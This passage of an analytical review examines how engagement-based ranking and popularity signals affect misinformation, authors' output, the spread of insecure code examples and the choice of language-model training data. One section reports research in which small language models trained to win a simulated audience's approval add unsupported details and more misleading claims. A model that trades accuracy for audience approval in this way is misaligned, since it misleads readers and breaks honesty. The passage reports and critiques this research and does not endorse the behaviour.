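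Some users concluded that one report would cancel 468 likes, but X explained that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts. Likes are on average more than a thousand times as likely as reports, so a report needs a large weight to matter.

A predicted reply is now worth ten likes instead of 27. With the new weights, post A in the earlier example scores 0.35 and post B scores 0.195, so post A, which gets quick reactions, has a much bigger lead. In Li and Gao's simulation, though, the new weights made no significant difference to low-credibility posts. The change should weaken the loop that Epstein and colleagues propose, because the same rise in the chance of a reply would now add 0.15 points instead of 0.405.

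These figures go out of date quickly because platforms often adjust their weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* pointed out about the 2023 formula. By late November 2026 the weight for a like had risen to 0.708, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who follows each release of the code. Mick also found labels for posts that fish for replies, with a note that X does not count predicted replies when it ranks those posts. One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that this rule was active.

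X may already treat some replies as poor evidence of a good post. In October, Elon Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Ranking posts by these predictions might reduce the reward for starting arguments, but false posts could still rank well if people read them to the end.

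### Exposure and belief

A feed can show people more false posts without making them believe more false things. People may scroll past a post, recognise its claim as false or see a correction underneath, and some will already have believed it.

Li and colleagues measured belief directly in their panel study. They surveyed one group of Americans five times around the 2020 presidential election and a second group seven times during the COVID-19 pandemic. For each survey, they picked true and false news stories that had recently drawn a lot of engagement on social media and asked participants to judge a central claim from each. They also had records of the sites and apps used by 624 participants in the first group and 1,010 in the second.

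Participants scored about 0.75 on average at telling true claims from false ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People who used Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram more did not score significantly worse, even if a platform was their main source of news. Those who reported using YouTube more scored very slightly better, as did those in the pandemic group who reported using Twitter more, but neither difference appeared in the tracking records.

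Earlier results are mostly small as well. *Social media's contribution to political misperceptions in U.S. Presidential elections* (Garrett, 2019) found that social media use slightly increased false beliefs about Barack Obama in 2012 but not about his opponent, and had no overall effect on beliefs about campaign issues in 2016. Li and colleagues cite an experiment from 2020 in which people who stopped using Facebook became slightly less likely to believe three false claims, though they also knew less about current events. This is some evidence that a platform can affect belief, since experiments are better suited than surveys to showing cause and effect.

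These findings are compatible with a real effect of ranking on exposure. Suppose someone sees 500 posts a day, one in a hundred of them from a low-credibility source, and a new formula cuts that share by 8%, as in Li and Gao's simulation. They would see 4.6 low-credibility posts a day instead of 5. No survey of a thousand people would detect a change in belief from that. An average across all users could also miss a serious effect on the small minority who see a large share of the false content online.

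The panel study measured how long people spent on each platform, not what the feed showed them, so an hour of conspiracy videos counted the same as an hour of newspaper clips. The study is therefore good evidence against a large, general effect of social media use on belief, but little evidence on whether one ranking formula is worse than another. The data come from 2020 and 2021, before X published the formula that Li and Gao rebuilt. Both topics attracted unusually heavy fact-checking, and Li and colleagues caution that the results might differ for subjects that get less scrutiny.

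## What do authors produce when engagement is the reward?

Authors on a ranked feed can see which posts do well and write more like them. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that this gradually changes the supply of information for everyone. Experiments on feeds would mostly miss this effect, because when researchers switch a few thousand users to a chronological feed, those users still see posts by authors who write for the ranked one. The whole platform could get worse without any difference appearing between those users and the rest. Clementson's article is a commentary, though, so evidence for the argument has to come from elsewhere.

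### A game with quality and tricks

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models the problem as a game in which two or more authors each make one item and decide how much quality and how many tricks to put in it. Quality means hard work that benefits readers, such as checking facts. Tricks are easy additions that raise engagement but make the item worse for readers, such as a sensational title or an offensive tone. Readers leave rather than consume an item that would make them worse off, and the platform shows each reader the most engaging item they would be willing to consume.

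In the simplest version, with q for quality and g for tricks:

engagement = q + g

author's cost = q + γg

reader's benefit = q − g/t + α

Here γ is the cost of a unit of tricks, which is always less than the cost of a unit of quality. t is the reader's tolerance for tricks, and α is the benefit of an item that took no effort. An author earns 1 if the platform shows their item, and pays the cost either way.

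Suppose γ is 0.2 and both t and α are 1. An author could choose any of these plans:

| Plan | Quality | Tricks | Cost | Engagement | Reader's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| A few tricks | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Many tricks | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 4 | −3 (reader leaves) |
| Both | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 |

A few tricks beat the quality-only plan with a quarter of the effort. But tricks alone can't raise engagement above 1, because the reader would leave. Above that level, the author has to add a unit of quality for each extra unit of tricks, so the best plan uses both.

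### Do quality and tricks go together?

This explains the first result, that items with more tricks are at least as high in quality as items with fewer. The result holds if all readers are equally tolerant of tricks and adding tricks takes some effort or money. If tolerance varies, it holds among items aimed at the same group of readers, but not necessarily across groups.

Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in survey data that Milli and colleagues had collected from 1,730 Twitter users. They measured tricks by how much anger readers saw in a tweet, and quality by the tweet's number of likes. The rank correlation between the two was 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For non-political tweets, the figures were only 0.05 and 0.004.

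These correlations are weak, and even stronger ones would be poor support for the model. Likes are an engagement metric, and in the model, tricks raise engagement whether or not the item is good. So angry tweets might get more likes just because anger attracts them. A proper test would need a measure of quality that doesn't come from users' reactions.

### What readers get from each ranking rule

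The other two results concern what readers end up with. Authors in the game have to vary their plans unpredictably, since a rival could narrowly beat any fixed one. Nobody spends more than 1, because that is all an author can win, and competition drives the expected profit to zero. With two authors, this means that each one's spending is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The example then gives these averages for the items that readers see:

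| Ranking rule | Cost of one unit of tricks | Average quality | Average benefit to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Random | any | 0 | 1 |
| Quality itself | any | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Immorlica and colleagues prove that average quality under engagement ranking falls as tricks become more expensive, provided that readers have equal tolerance and α is above −1. If tricks are free, an author who spends the maximum of 1 can buy one unit of quality. If tricks cost 0.5, two thirds of the money goes on tricks and only a third on quality. The researchers suggest that platforms publish their ranking formulas, because authors would then waste less effort working out how to game them.

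The example gives a reason to doubt this advice. Quality is highest when tricks take no effort, but authors then add so many that readers get no benefit. Readers end up slightly better off when tricks take more effort. Judged by the benefit to readers, Meta's secrecy about some of its signals looks more sensible.

Under random recommendation, authors gain nothing from effort, so they invest in neither quality nor tricks. Readers still benefit from an effortless item. That benefit is 1 in the example, far more than they get under engagement ranking. This third result requires α to be above zero, so an effortless item must be worth reading. A friend's quick note may well be, but an effortless answer to a technical question probably isn't. If α is zero or less, readers get no benefit under either rule. When readers differ in tolerance, engagement ranking sometimes does better than random recommendation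 and sometimes worse.

Ranking by quality beats both, but platforms usually can't observe quality directly. If readers differ enough, ranking by quality can even produce more engagement than ranking by engagement, because authors competing for engagement may each aim at one group of readers too small to justify much investment.

### Tricks that readers can't see

Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge that their model simplifies by assuming readers know how much they will benefit from an item before they consume it. This assumption matters because under engagement ranking, authors invest in quality only to stop readers from leaving. Readers can often recognise a sensational title, but they won't leave because of a bug or a missing caveat they haven't noticed.

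Suppose the readers in the example don't notice tricks. The plan that spends 0.8 on tricks alone then gets an engagement of 4, more than any other plan in the first table. Quality and tricks no longer rise together, and an author who invests in quality loses. A confident tone could work like this when readers can't check the claim. Engagement ranking may therefore be worse for technical content with hidden errors than it appears in the model.

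The model also leaves out reputation, since each author makes one item and never meets the same reader again. Authors in the model use tricks on purpose, whereas Lundblad's bug was an honest mistake. An author might learn that short answers get votes, and so write more of them and leave out more conditions, without meaning to mislead anyone.

### Paying journalists by the click

*Incentivizing Engagement* (Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a Kenyan news site that tested how real authors respond to this reward. The site's freelance writers chose their own topics and normally earned 100 shillings, a little under a dollar, for each published article. For five months from September 2017, the site kept 72 randomly chosen writers on this contract and paid 74 others only by pageviews, with nothing for an article that got fewer than 400 views.

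The writers on pay-per-click published 74% fewer articles, but their total daily views rose by 107%. They reported spending about eight more minutes (25%) on each article. The share of their articles about politics rose by 33 percentage points, and the share about national rather than local news rose by 19 points. Their headlines had fewer positive words, and their articles were more negative. The articles also scored higher for toxicity, though this result did not hold in all of the researchers' checks.

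Competition between the two groups may explain some of the shift in topics. Writers on the old contract covered less politics than before, perhaps because editors rejected stories that duplicated ones already submitted. So the 33-point gap could overstate how much writers would change if everyone had the same contract.

Editors, who didn't know which contract a writer had, gave each article a single rating from 1 to 5 for accuracy, depth, impartiality and style. The average rating fell by a statistically insignificant 0.04, and the margin of error makes a drop of more than about 0.2 unlikely. So the extra effort went into attracting readers without noticeably changing the articles' quality by the editors' standards. But because the rating combined four qualities, the effect on accuracy alone is unknown, and an editor could easily miss a wrong figure in a well-written article.

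The experiment is good evidence that engagement rewards change what authors produce, but weaker evidence that authors learn exactly which articles will attract readers. Writers had to predict how many views each article would get, and those on pay-per-click did not become more accurate. They seem to have known that politics attracts readers without knowing which political story would do well. Another limitation is that the experiment changed writers' pay rather than a ranking formula, and most people who post online earn nothing from clicks.

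### When authors have other goals

Authors who care about something besides engagement may respond to it much less. *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates' Issue Agendas on Twitter?* (Ramaswamy and Bailey, 2026) analysed more than 3.4 million tweets by candidates for the US Congress in 2020 and 2022. Tweets about divisive issues such as guns, abortion and January 6th got much more engagement than tweets about the economy, health care or education, but candidates still wrote mostly about the latter, which voters cared about more. Even the candidates who gained the most engagement from divisive issues were no more likely than others to discuss them.

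Part of the explanation is that the reward shrinks when a candidate keeps returning to the same divisive issue. But it usually stays higher than the reward for other topics, so Ramaswamy and Bailey suggest that candidates also want to seem in step with their voters. The study is observational, and it covers topics rather than tone or accuracy, so candidates might still chase engagement by being ruder about health care. Even so, its findings seriously challenge the idea that authors simply follow engagement, because politicians have strong reasons to want attention.

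Most social media platforms show how many likes a post gets, but not how many negative reactions. Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll (2023), in *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression*, simulated authors who learn from these counts. The simulated authors generally expressed more extreme opinions when they couldn't see the negative count. Twitter data and online experiments supported some of the model's main assumptions and predictions. Stack Overflow does show authors their downvotes, but these don't alert them to bugs that voters miss.

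### Language models trained to win an audience

A language model can be trained directly on audience reactions, without the voters or professional pride that might restrain a human author. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models this way, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote social media posts about news articles, campaign statements for political candidates and sales pitches for products, with instructions to stay truthful.

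For each article, candidate or product, a language model wrote two versions of a text. GPT-4o mini played 20 people with different personalities, who each commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the version most of them preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They tested the trained models on new material and used GPT-4o to check the output for false or misleading claims.

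The table gives the results for text feedback. A trained model would win 50% of its contests against the original if it were no better at appealing to the simulated audience.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Texts with false or misleading claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
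| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

The 188.6% increase in social media disinformation highlighted in the abstract is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's rate fell on the same task, and averaged over the two models, the rate rose only from 4.7% to 5.2%. In the election task, both models made more false claims as they won more votes. El and Zou also measured populist language and encouragement of harmful behaviour. Overall, bad behaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure.

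The sales results don't fit well with their description of a bargain in which models gain an audience but become less honest. Qwen hardly sold more after training, yet its rate of misleading claims rose by about 40%. Llama sold considerably more, and its rate rose by 14%. If misleading claims won customers, Llama's rate should have risen more than Qwen's.

Two of the paper's examples suggest another explanation. In one, the source article says a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, killed at least 78 people. The original model's post gave no number, while the model trained with text feedback wrote that 80 had died. In the other, the original model didn't mention what a watch case was made of, and the trained model called it silicone, which the product description doesn't say. In both cases the trained model added a specific detail that its source didn't support. The simulated audience saw only the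 finished texts, so it could reward a detail for sounding informative but couldn't check it.

El and Zou tested real people's reactions only for sales. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% with the simulated audience. This is encouraging for the simulation, but they didn't test whether people would also prefer Qwen's social media posts, where false claims increased most. The simulated audience also only chose between two posts, whereas people using a real feed decide whether to like or share a post.

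## How does a flawed example get from a popular page into working software?

A flawed example can do damage well beyond its page once programmers paste the code into their own software. In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi (2025) followed one such example through 15 years of popular pages, then looked for the same flaw in public projects and in programs written by chatbots.

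### A file server that gives away private files

The example is a few lines of code for Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers. The code is meant to let visitors download files from one public folder. For each request, the program adds the requested address to the folder's path and sends back whatever file it finds there. But an address can include steps that mean "go up one folder", and the program never checks where they lead. With enough of these steps, a visitor can leave the public folder and read any file the program can open, including files that hold passwords. Security researchers call this flaw path traversal.

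The oldest copy that Akhoundali and colleagues found is on Gist, a service from the code-hosting site GitHub for sharing short pieces of code. Users had given it 543 stars, which work much like bookmarks, and copied it to their own accounts 204 times. Several readers noticed the flaw.

| Year | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | GitHub Gist | The example appears |
| 2012 | GitHub Gist | A reader points out the flaw |
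| 2014 | GitHub Gist | A second reader does the same, but another tests the code and replies that it is safe |
| 2015 | Mozilla's pages for developers | A community-written document includes the code |
| 2015 | Stack Overflow | The code appears in an answer, and later edits leave the flaw in place |
| 2016 | Stack Overflow (another question) | A reader suspects the flaw but can't confirm it |
| 2018 | GitHub Gist | Another reader warns of the flaw, and someone insists that they have misunderstood |
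| 2022 | Mozilla's pages for developers | The document gets a fix |

One of the Stack Overflow pages has had more than 758,000 views. Several Node.js courses taught the same code, and it also appeared in YouTube tutorials, according to Universiteit Leiden's *Vulnerability in open-source code has been floating around for 15 years* (2025).

### Why the warnings failed

Lundblad's bug survived because voters didn't see it, but in this case readers publicly described the flaw at least three times, and others overruled them.

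Akhoundali and colleagues think the main reason is how developers test. Web browsers and curl, a common tool for sending web requests, tidy an address before sending it. They work out where the "go up one folder" steps lead and remove them, so the server receives an ordinary request for a file in the public folder. A developer who tries the attack in a browser sees it fail and concludes that the server is safe, although the browser stopped the attack. Attackers can use software that sends the address unchanged.

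The readers who reasoned from the code were right and the one who tested it was wrong, although someone who has run code usually knows more about it than someone who has only read it. A working demonstration of the attack could have settled the argument, but nobody posted one. Akhoundali and colleagues have since added information about the flaw to the Gist and to both Stack Overflow pages.

### How many projects have the flaw?

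To see how far the flaw had spread, the researchers searched GitHub for files that used the same set of functions and found 41,870, from 40,546 projects. A program that analyses code without running it flagged 8,397 of these files as suspicious, and 4,489 of those started up automatically. The researchers put a file of random text outside each server's public folder and tried to read it through the server, which worked on 1,756 of them. They could also crash 484 of those 1,756 by requesting an enormous file.

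Because the researchers actually carried out the attack, this count should contain very few false alarms, but it is probably too low. GitHub's code search returns at most 1,000 results at a time, and the researchers' workaround still missed some projects. They also ran by hand the 30 most popular projects that had failed to start automatically, and nine were vulnerable.

But the researchers attacked copies on their own machine, so the count doesn't show how many live servers exposed private files to the public. A few maintainers replied that they used the code only for development or testing. The researchers answer that even a test server can give an attacker on the network a way in.

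They sent full details of the flaw and a proposed fix to 464 projects, and 63 (14%) repaired it. They contacted 31 very popular projects privately, of which 13 fixed the flaw. The other 433 received a public proposal that they could accept with a click, and 50 fixed it. One of the repaired projects was material for a web development course at a leading US university. Two maintainers mistook the message for spam, and some projects no longer had maintainers.

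Most of the 1,756 projects never received these details, partly because many were abandoned or had hardly any users. Universiteit Leiden reported that about 1,600 projects had been patched, but that is the number of fixes the researchers had generated and tested on their own copies.

### Chatbots and the same flaw

Akhoundali and colleagues also asked eight chatbots to write a file server of this kind without using ready-made libraries. Ten times per chatbot, they asked for the program without mentioning security, then asked the chatbot to make it secure. Another ten times, they asked for a secure program from the start.

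| Request | Vulnerable programs out of 80 |
|---|---|
| A file server, with no mention of security | 76 (95%) |
| The same program after a follow-up request to secure it | 42 (52.5%) |
| A secure file server from the start | 56 (70%) |

The eight systems included GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, and Microsoft's Copilot, whose creative, balanced and precise modes the researchers counted separately. GPT-3.5 and Copilot's balanced mode never produced a secure program. These systems date from roughly 2022 to 2024, so the percentages may be very different for current models. The ban on libraries also made the task harder, because established libraries for serving files already include the missing check.

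GPT-4 did much better at repairing the flaw when the researchers told it exactly what to do. At first they asked chatbots for a fix without specifying one, and got unrelated changes, poor code and sometimes new security holes. They then designed their own fix, which refuses any request containing the step up, and had GPT-4 adapt it to each project. This produced the 1,600 working fixes, which typically added five lines.

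The researchers conclude that the chatbots learned the flaw from its many public copies, though they can't tell whether the GitHub projects or the teaching material had the bigger effect. This is plausible, since models train on pages like these. A simpler explanation is that the flaw is a missing check, which anyone writing the shortest program that does the job will leave out, whether or not they have seen the example. A better test would compare this mistake with one that is just as easy to make but rare in public code. If models made the common mistake much more often, the copies would be the likely cause.

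### Did the projects copy the popular pages?

The same doubt applies to the 1,756 projects. Flawed code stayed on popular pages for years after readers had pointed out the problem, but the history of the example only suggests that the projects got the code from those pages.

The timing is consistent with copying from popular pages. The number of vulnerable files added each year grew until 2017, soon after the code had reached Mozilla and Stack Overflow, and grew again from 2019, when a popular free course came out. But the number of programmers was rising too, and the researchers say the link to the course needs more evidence. They also searched for the functions the code uses, not its exact wording, so some programmers may have made the same mistake independently. Others may have copied the code from another project instead of a popular page.

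### Matching code in Android apps

Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, looked for copied code on a much larger scale. They collected 3,834 different security-related snippets from Stack Overflow questions and answers about Android. They trained a classifier on examples they had labelled by hand, and it marked 1,161 of the snippets (30%) as insecure.

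They then searched 1.3 million free Android apps for these snippets. Apps come in compiled form, without their source code, so the researchers compared how data moved through each function. They also required a match to contain the same fixed values and calls to security functions. By this standard, 15.4% of the apps contained security-related code from Stack Overflow, and 97.9% of those had at least one insecure snippet.

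The 97.9% figure depends heavily on one snippet, which appeared in 180,388 of the 196,403 affected apps. It switches off the certificate check that protects an encrypted connection. In Java, a programmer does this by writing three functions with fixed names and leaving them empty, so two people who had never seen the same page would write almost identical code. Because empty functions contain nothing to compare, the researchers identified this snippet by the function names. A match is therefore good evidence that an app doesn't check certificates properly, but weak evidence that its author copied the code from Stack Overflow. The other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4% of all the apps studied.

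The split between questions and answers raises the same doubt. Of the 200,672 apps with matching code, 198,347 matched a snippet in a question and only 40,786 matched one in an answer. Someone looking for a solution would normally copy an answer. Many askers and app authors probably took the same code from somewhere else, or wrote it in the same obvious way.

Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully prove where the code came from, but they consider Stack Overflow very likely, partly because snippets found in more apps also had more views. Among insecure snippets in answers, the quarter found in the most apps averaged 11,915 page views and a score of 7.2, compared with 7,805 views and a score of 6.4 for the quarter found in the fewest. We'd expect this if popular pages spread their mistakes, but a common task would also bring a page more views and lead more people to write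 similar code on their own.

Security warnings didn't seem to deter copying. Insecure snippets with a warning in the comments appeared in more apps than those without one. This is more likely because busy pages attract more comments of every kind than because the warnings encouraged copying.

### Flawed tutorials in search results

Unruh, Shastry and colleagues (2017) provide firmer evidence of copying, but for far fewer cases, in *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery*. They ran six Google searches that a beginner in web programming might make, such as "mysql tutorial", and read the top five results for each. Nine of the 30 tutorials had a security hole. Six allowed SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor inserts their own commands into a database query. The other three let a visitor run code in other people's browsers.

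The researchers turned the flawed passages into search templates that ignored variable names and the wording of any text. They searched 64,415 projects in PHP, a language for building websites, and found 820 matching passages. A manual check found that 117 of these were vulnerable. Only eight of the 117 were replicas of tutorial code, all from one database tutorial on Google's first page of results.

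For the rest, similarity was weak evidence of copying. One template, made from a database tutorial, matched code that opened an image file and had the same type of flaw as the Node.js file server. Whoever wrote that code probably didn't copy it from a database tutorial. The two passages look alike because both pass a visitor's input to a sensitive function without checking it.

Fischer and colleagues counted every match and found 196,403 apps with insecure code, while Unruh and colleagues looked for replicas and found eight. Eight is probably an undercount, since the search would have missed copied code if a programmer had added a line in the middle, and it covered only public projects of less than 3 MB. Even so, the two results show how much the count depends on the standard of proof.

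All eight replicas were in little-known projects. The researchers found two vulnerable passages of any origin in the 6,314 most popular projects (0.03%), compared with 80 in the 42,064 least popular (0.19%). They suggest that better-known projects had moved to newer database functions that prevent the classic form of SQL injection. Popularity partly indicated safety here, but the middle group did no better than the least popular one, with 35 vulnerable passages in 16,037 projects (0.22%).

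### Why a correction doesn't reach the copies

Stack Overflow users fix some flawed answers, so projects could in principle pick up the corrections. Jallow, Schilling and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do in *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution*, by searching 11,479 popular GitHub projects for 1.5 million snippets that users had edited at least once. They found matching code in 2,824 projects, and 2,109 of these had at least one snippet that had since changed on Stack Overflow.

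Most of the changes had nothing to do with security or bugs. After checking the likely ones by hand, the researchers found 43 projects that lacked a fix for a bug or vulnerability. That is only about 0.4% of all the projects, although nearly a fifth had outdated code. The true share lacking a fix is probably higher, because the researchers could find a flaw only if someone had mentioned it on Stack Overflow.

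They also compared each snippet's edit history with the history of the matching code on GitHub. They found no sign that any project had carried over a later change to the snippet.

Projects miss fixes to pasted code because the snippet has no connection to its source. Software libraries have version numbers, so automatic tools can alert a project when a new version fixes a flaw, but nothing similar exists for pasted code. The project usually has no record of where the code came from, and Stack Overflow has no record of who copied it. A link to the source only helps if someone goes back to check it, and 13 of the 43 projects included a link to Stack Overflow but still missed the fix.

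Developers who copy code from an online answer might have to keep checking it for years before a flaw is fixed. One answer from 2009 gave Java code for handling XML, a common data format, and its author edited it in February 2011. The edited version entered Apache Lucene-Solr, a widely used search program, in January 2012. Almost ten years after the edit, a commenter pointed out that a malicious XML file could make this code disclose confidential data. The answer was fixed in March 2021, when the flawed version had been in Lucene-Solr for nine years.

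Jallow and colleagues studied 29 cases in which a commenter had warned about the flaw. In 17 of them, the project had added the code before the first warning, which came 1,060 days later on average. In the other 12, the warning had already been there for an average of 495 days when the project added the code. A tool that shows warnings when someone copies code could have helped only in those 12 cases. To help in the other 17, it would have had to monitor the page and alert the project later.

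Matching code need not mean copying in this study either. The researchers counted only code that was on Stack Overflow before it appeared in the project, but the code in both places could have come from an older tutorial. Where a passage matched several posts, they chose the most likely source by a set of rules, such as preferring answers over questions and popular posts over unpopular ones. They tested the rules on 315 passages that credited a Stack Overflow answer, and the rules picked the credited answer 304 times (96.5%). This is good evidence that the rules can identify the right post when code is known to have been copied from the site, but it doesn't show how many of the uncredited matches came from there.

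The origin of the code matters little for security, because a project with an unfixed hole is at risk wherever the code came from. It matters much more for the claim that popular pages spread errors, because if a programmer got the code elsewhere, the page's votes and search ranking did not help spread it. The best evidence for the claim is the credits in those 13 projects, the eight replicas of one tutorial and the public Java code that links to Lundblad's answer. These cases show that people copy from popular pages, but most people who copy give no credit, so nobody knows how common it is.

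Projects often repair the code once someone tells them about the flaw. Jallow and colleagues contacted all 43 projects, and 33 (77%) fixed the problem, while three replied that they no longer maintained the software. That rate is much higher than the 14% for the file server, probably because Jallow and colleagues had chosen popular, well-maintained projects. Of the very popular projects that Akhoundali and colleagues contacted privately, 42% made the repair. For active projects, the main obstacle may be that nobody tells them about the flaw.

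## How do votes, stars and ratings enter the training of language models?

Errors on popular pages can also spread without anyone copying them, because language models learn from the same pages. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. They then train it on examples of good answers. Finally, they let it write its own answers and reward the better ones, which makes similar answers more likely. The rewards often depend on preference data, which show which answers people rated higher than others.

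Popularity can enter a language model's training when developers choose the text it learns from, when they use votes on old posts as preference data, and when users or paid raters judge the model's own answers.

### Choosing text by karma and stars

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, an early language model trained on 40 GB of internet text. According to a note in the *gpt-2* repository, OpenAI took this text from pages linked on Reddit with at least 3 karma. It treated karma as a sign that other users had found a link interesting, "whether educational or funny". The threshold removes pages that nobody liked, but it can't separate a sound tutorial from a flawed one.

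*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the model matched or beat three of four baseline systems on a reading test without using the test's training examples. That result doesn't show how much the karma threshold contributed.

GitHub stars are the obvious equivalent for code. *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018) reported that three in four developers said they consider stars before using or contributing to a project, and some early teams used stars to select training data. *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this helps by training small models on Java, JavaScript and Python code, once with all the files and once with only those from projects with at least five stars.

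| Language | All files | Files from projects with 5+ stars | Missing lines reproduced exactly, all files | Missing lines reproduced exactly, 5+ stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 75.6 GB | 26.6 GB | 42% | 37% |
| Java | 110 GB | 35.8 GB | 64% | 54% |
| JavaScript | 82.7 GB | 20.8 GB | 61% | 57% |

The star filter made the models worse. They solved 3 to 6 percentage points fewer programming problems than models trained without it, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts passed hidden tests. The filter removed about 69% of the data, which could explain the drop, but Ben Allal and colleagues point out that the filtered and unfiltered models diverged early in training, before either would have run short of new files.

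*OpenCoder* (2024) repeated the comparison with slightly larger models and also advised against the filter. It attributes the result to starred code being less diverse, though it may be better on average. Stars also belong to a whole project, so the filter keeps even the least useful files in a popular project and discards good code in unknown ones. The tests in both comparisons were largely short, self-contained problems, and starred projects might be more useful for learning how large programs fit together.

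Some developers still use stars to filter training data. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) required at least ten stars for the GitHub projects its team collected. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) took bug reports and proposed changes only from projects with more than ten stars, but filtered ordinary code by counting signs of noise in each file. A minimum seems more sensible for bug reports than for code, since a project that nobody uses won't have many bug reports.

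### Fake stars

Anyone can buy GitHub stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for finding them. It looks for accounts that star a single project and then do almost nothing else, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that repeatedly star the same projects within short periods.

Researchers found 6.0 million suspected fake GitHub stars given between July 2019 and December 2024, about 1.8% of all stars in that period. After a stricter check, 18,617 projects appeared to have run a fake-star campaign. At the peak in July 2024, projects with such campaigns made up 16.7% of all projects that received at least 50 stars that month.

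A single batch of 50 stars would take an unknown project well past a ten-star threshold. But these campaigns have probably had little effect on training data. GitHub had already deleted 90% of the projects by the time the researchers checked, and most had been active for less than ten days, so anyone collecting code later would have missed them. Many seem to have been malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots.

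However, the tool ignores projects with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars, so it would miss someone who bought only the ten or so needed to pass a training filter.

### Votes inside today's quality filters

Developers now often filter web pages with a small program, called a classifier, trained to recognise text that resembles chosen examples. *DataComp-LM* (2024) trained its classifier on 200,000 good examples and 200,000 ordinary web pages. Half of the good examples were instructions and answers from a dataset called OpenHermes 2.5. The rest came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit community where people explain things in simple language. The researchers joined each question to its highest-scoring answer, which needed a score of at least 5. They then ran the classifier over a large collection of web pages and kept the top 10%.

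Karma therefore helps define what a good page looks like, though it no longer picks individual pages. The classifier scores text by its words and pairs of neighbouring words, so it can learn what a popular explanation sounds like but can't check whether an explanation is correct. Transcripts of Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's two physics videos would probably get similar scores, even though one video is wrong and the other is correct.

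The classifier's scores may also depend on a page's format. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined pages with extreme scores and suggested that the classifier had learned to rate news articles as low quality because the good examples in its training data all looked like questions and answers.

Despite this, the filter works well enough that others have adopted it. *GneissWeb* (2025) used the same classifier alongside one of its own, and *MiniCPM4* (2025) included the Reddit explanations among its good examples. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (September 2026) still credited it with strong results.

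Newer classifiers can do better. The one in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) was 1.35 times as efficient, so a model needed about a quarter less computing to reach the same result on general web text. Beam's developers also followed a method from *Olmo 3* (2025) that sorts pages into 20 tiers and repeats the better tiers more often during training. If the classifier overrates an inaccurate page, the model may train on it several times.

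Other teams ask a large language model to rate the text. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes ratings of educational quality from 0 to 5, which a smaller program then learned to imitate. *Seed-Coder* (2025) used ratings from 0 to 10 to drop roughly the worst tenth of code files. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025), the criteria included readability, modular structure and naming, but the ratings brought only limited gains. The researchers got better results by having a model rewrite the code.

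Such ratings don't depend on votes, but they can miss the same kinds of errors. Lundblad's byte formatter is short, tidy and easy to read, so it would probably pass.

### The "brain rot" experiment

A more direct way to test the effect of popularity is to train one model on popular posts and another on unpopular ones. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) did this with Twitter posts in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. Their "junk" posts were shorter than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) and had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. The control posts were longer than 100 tokens and had no engagement. They further trained four finished chat models on 1.22 million tokens of either junk or control posts, then gave them all the same short training in following instructions.

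The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, the worst affected model. It also includes comparisons with randomly chosen posts and with ordinary web text.

| Further training on | School science questions, answered step by step | Finding information in long texts | Compliance with harmful requests (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Ordinary web text | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
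| Long posts without engagement | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Short, popular posts lowered scores the most on all three tests, but popularity did not cause all of the drop. On long texts, random posts caused most of the same drop. On science questions, random posts were no worse than ordinary web text, while short, popular posts lowered scores by almost ten points more.

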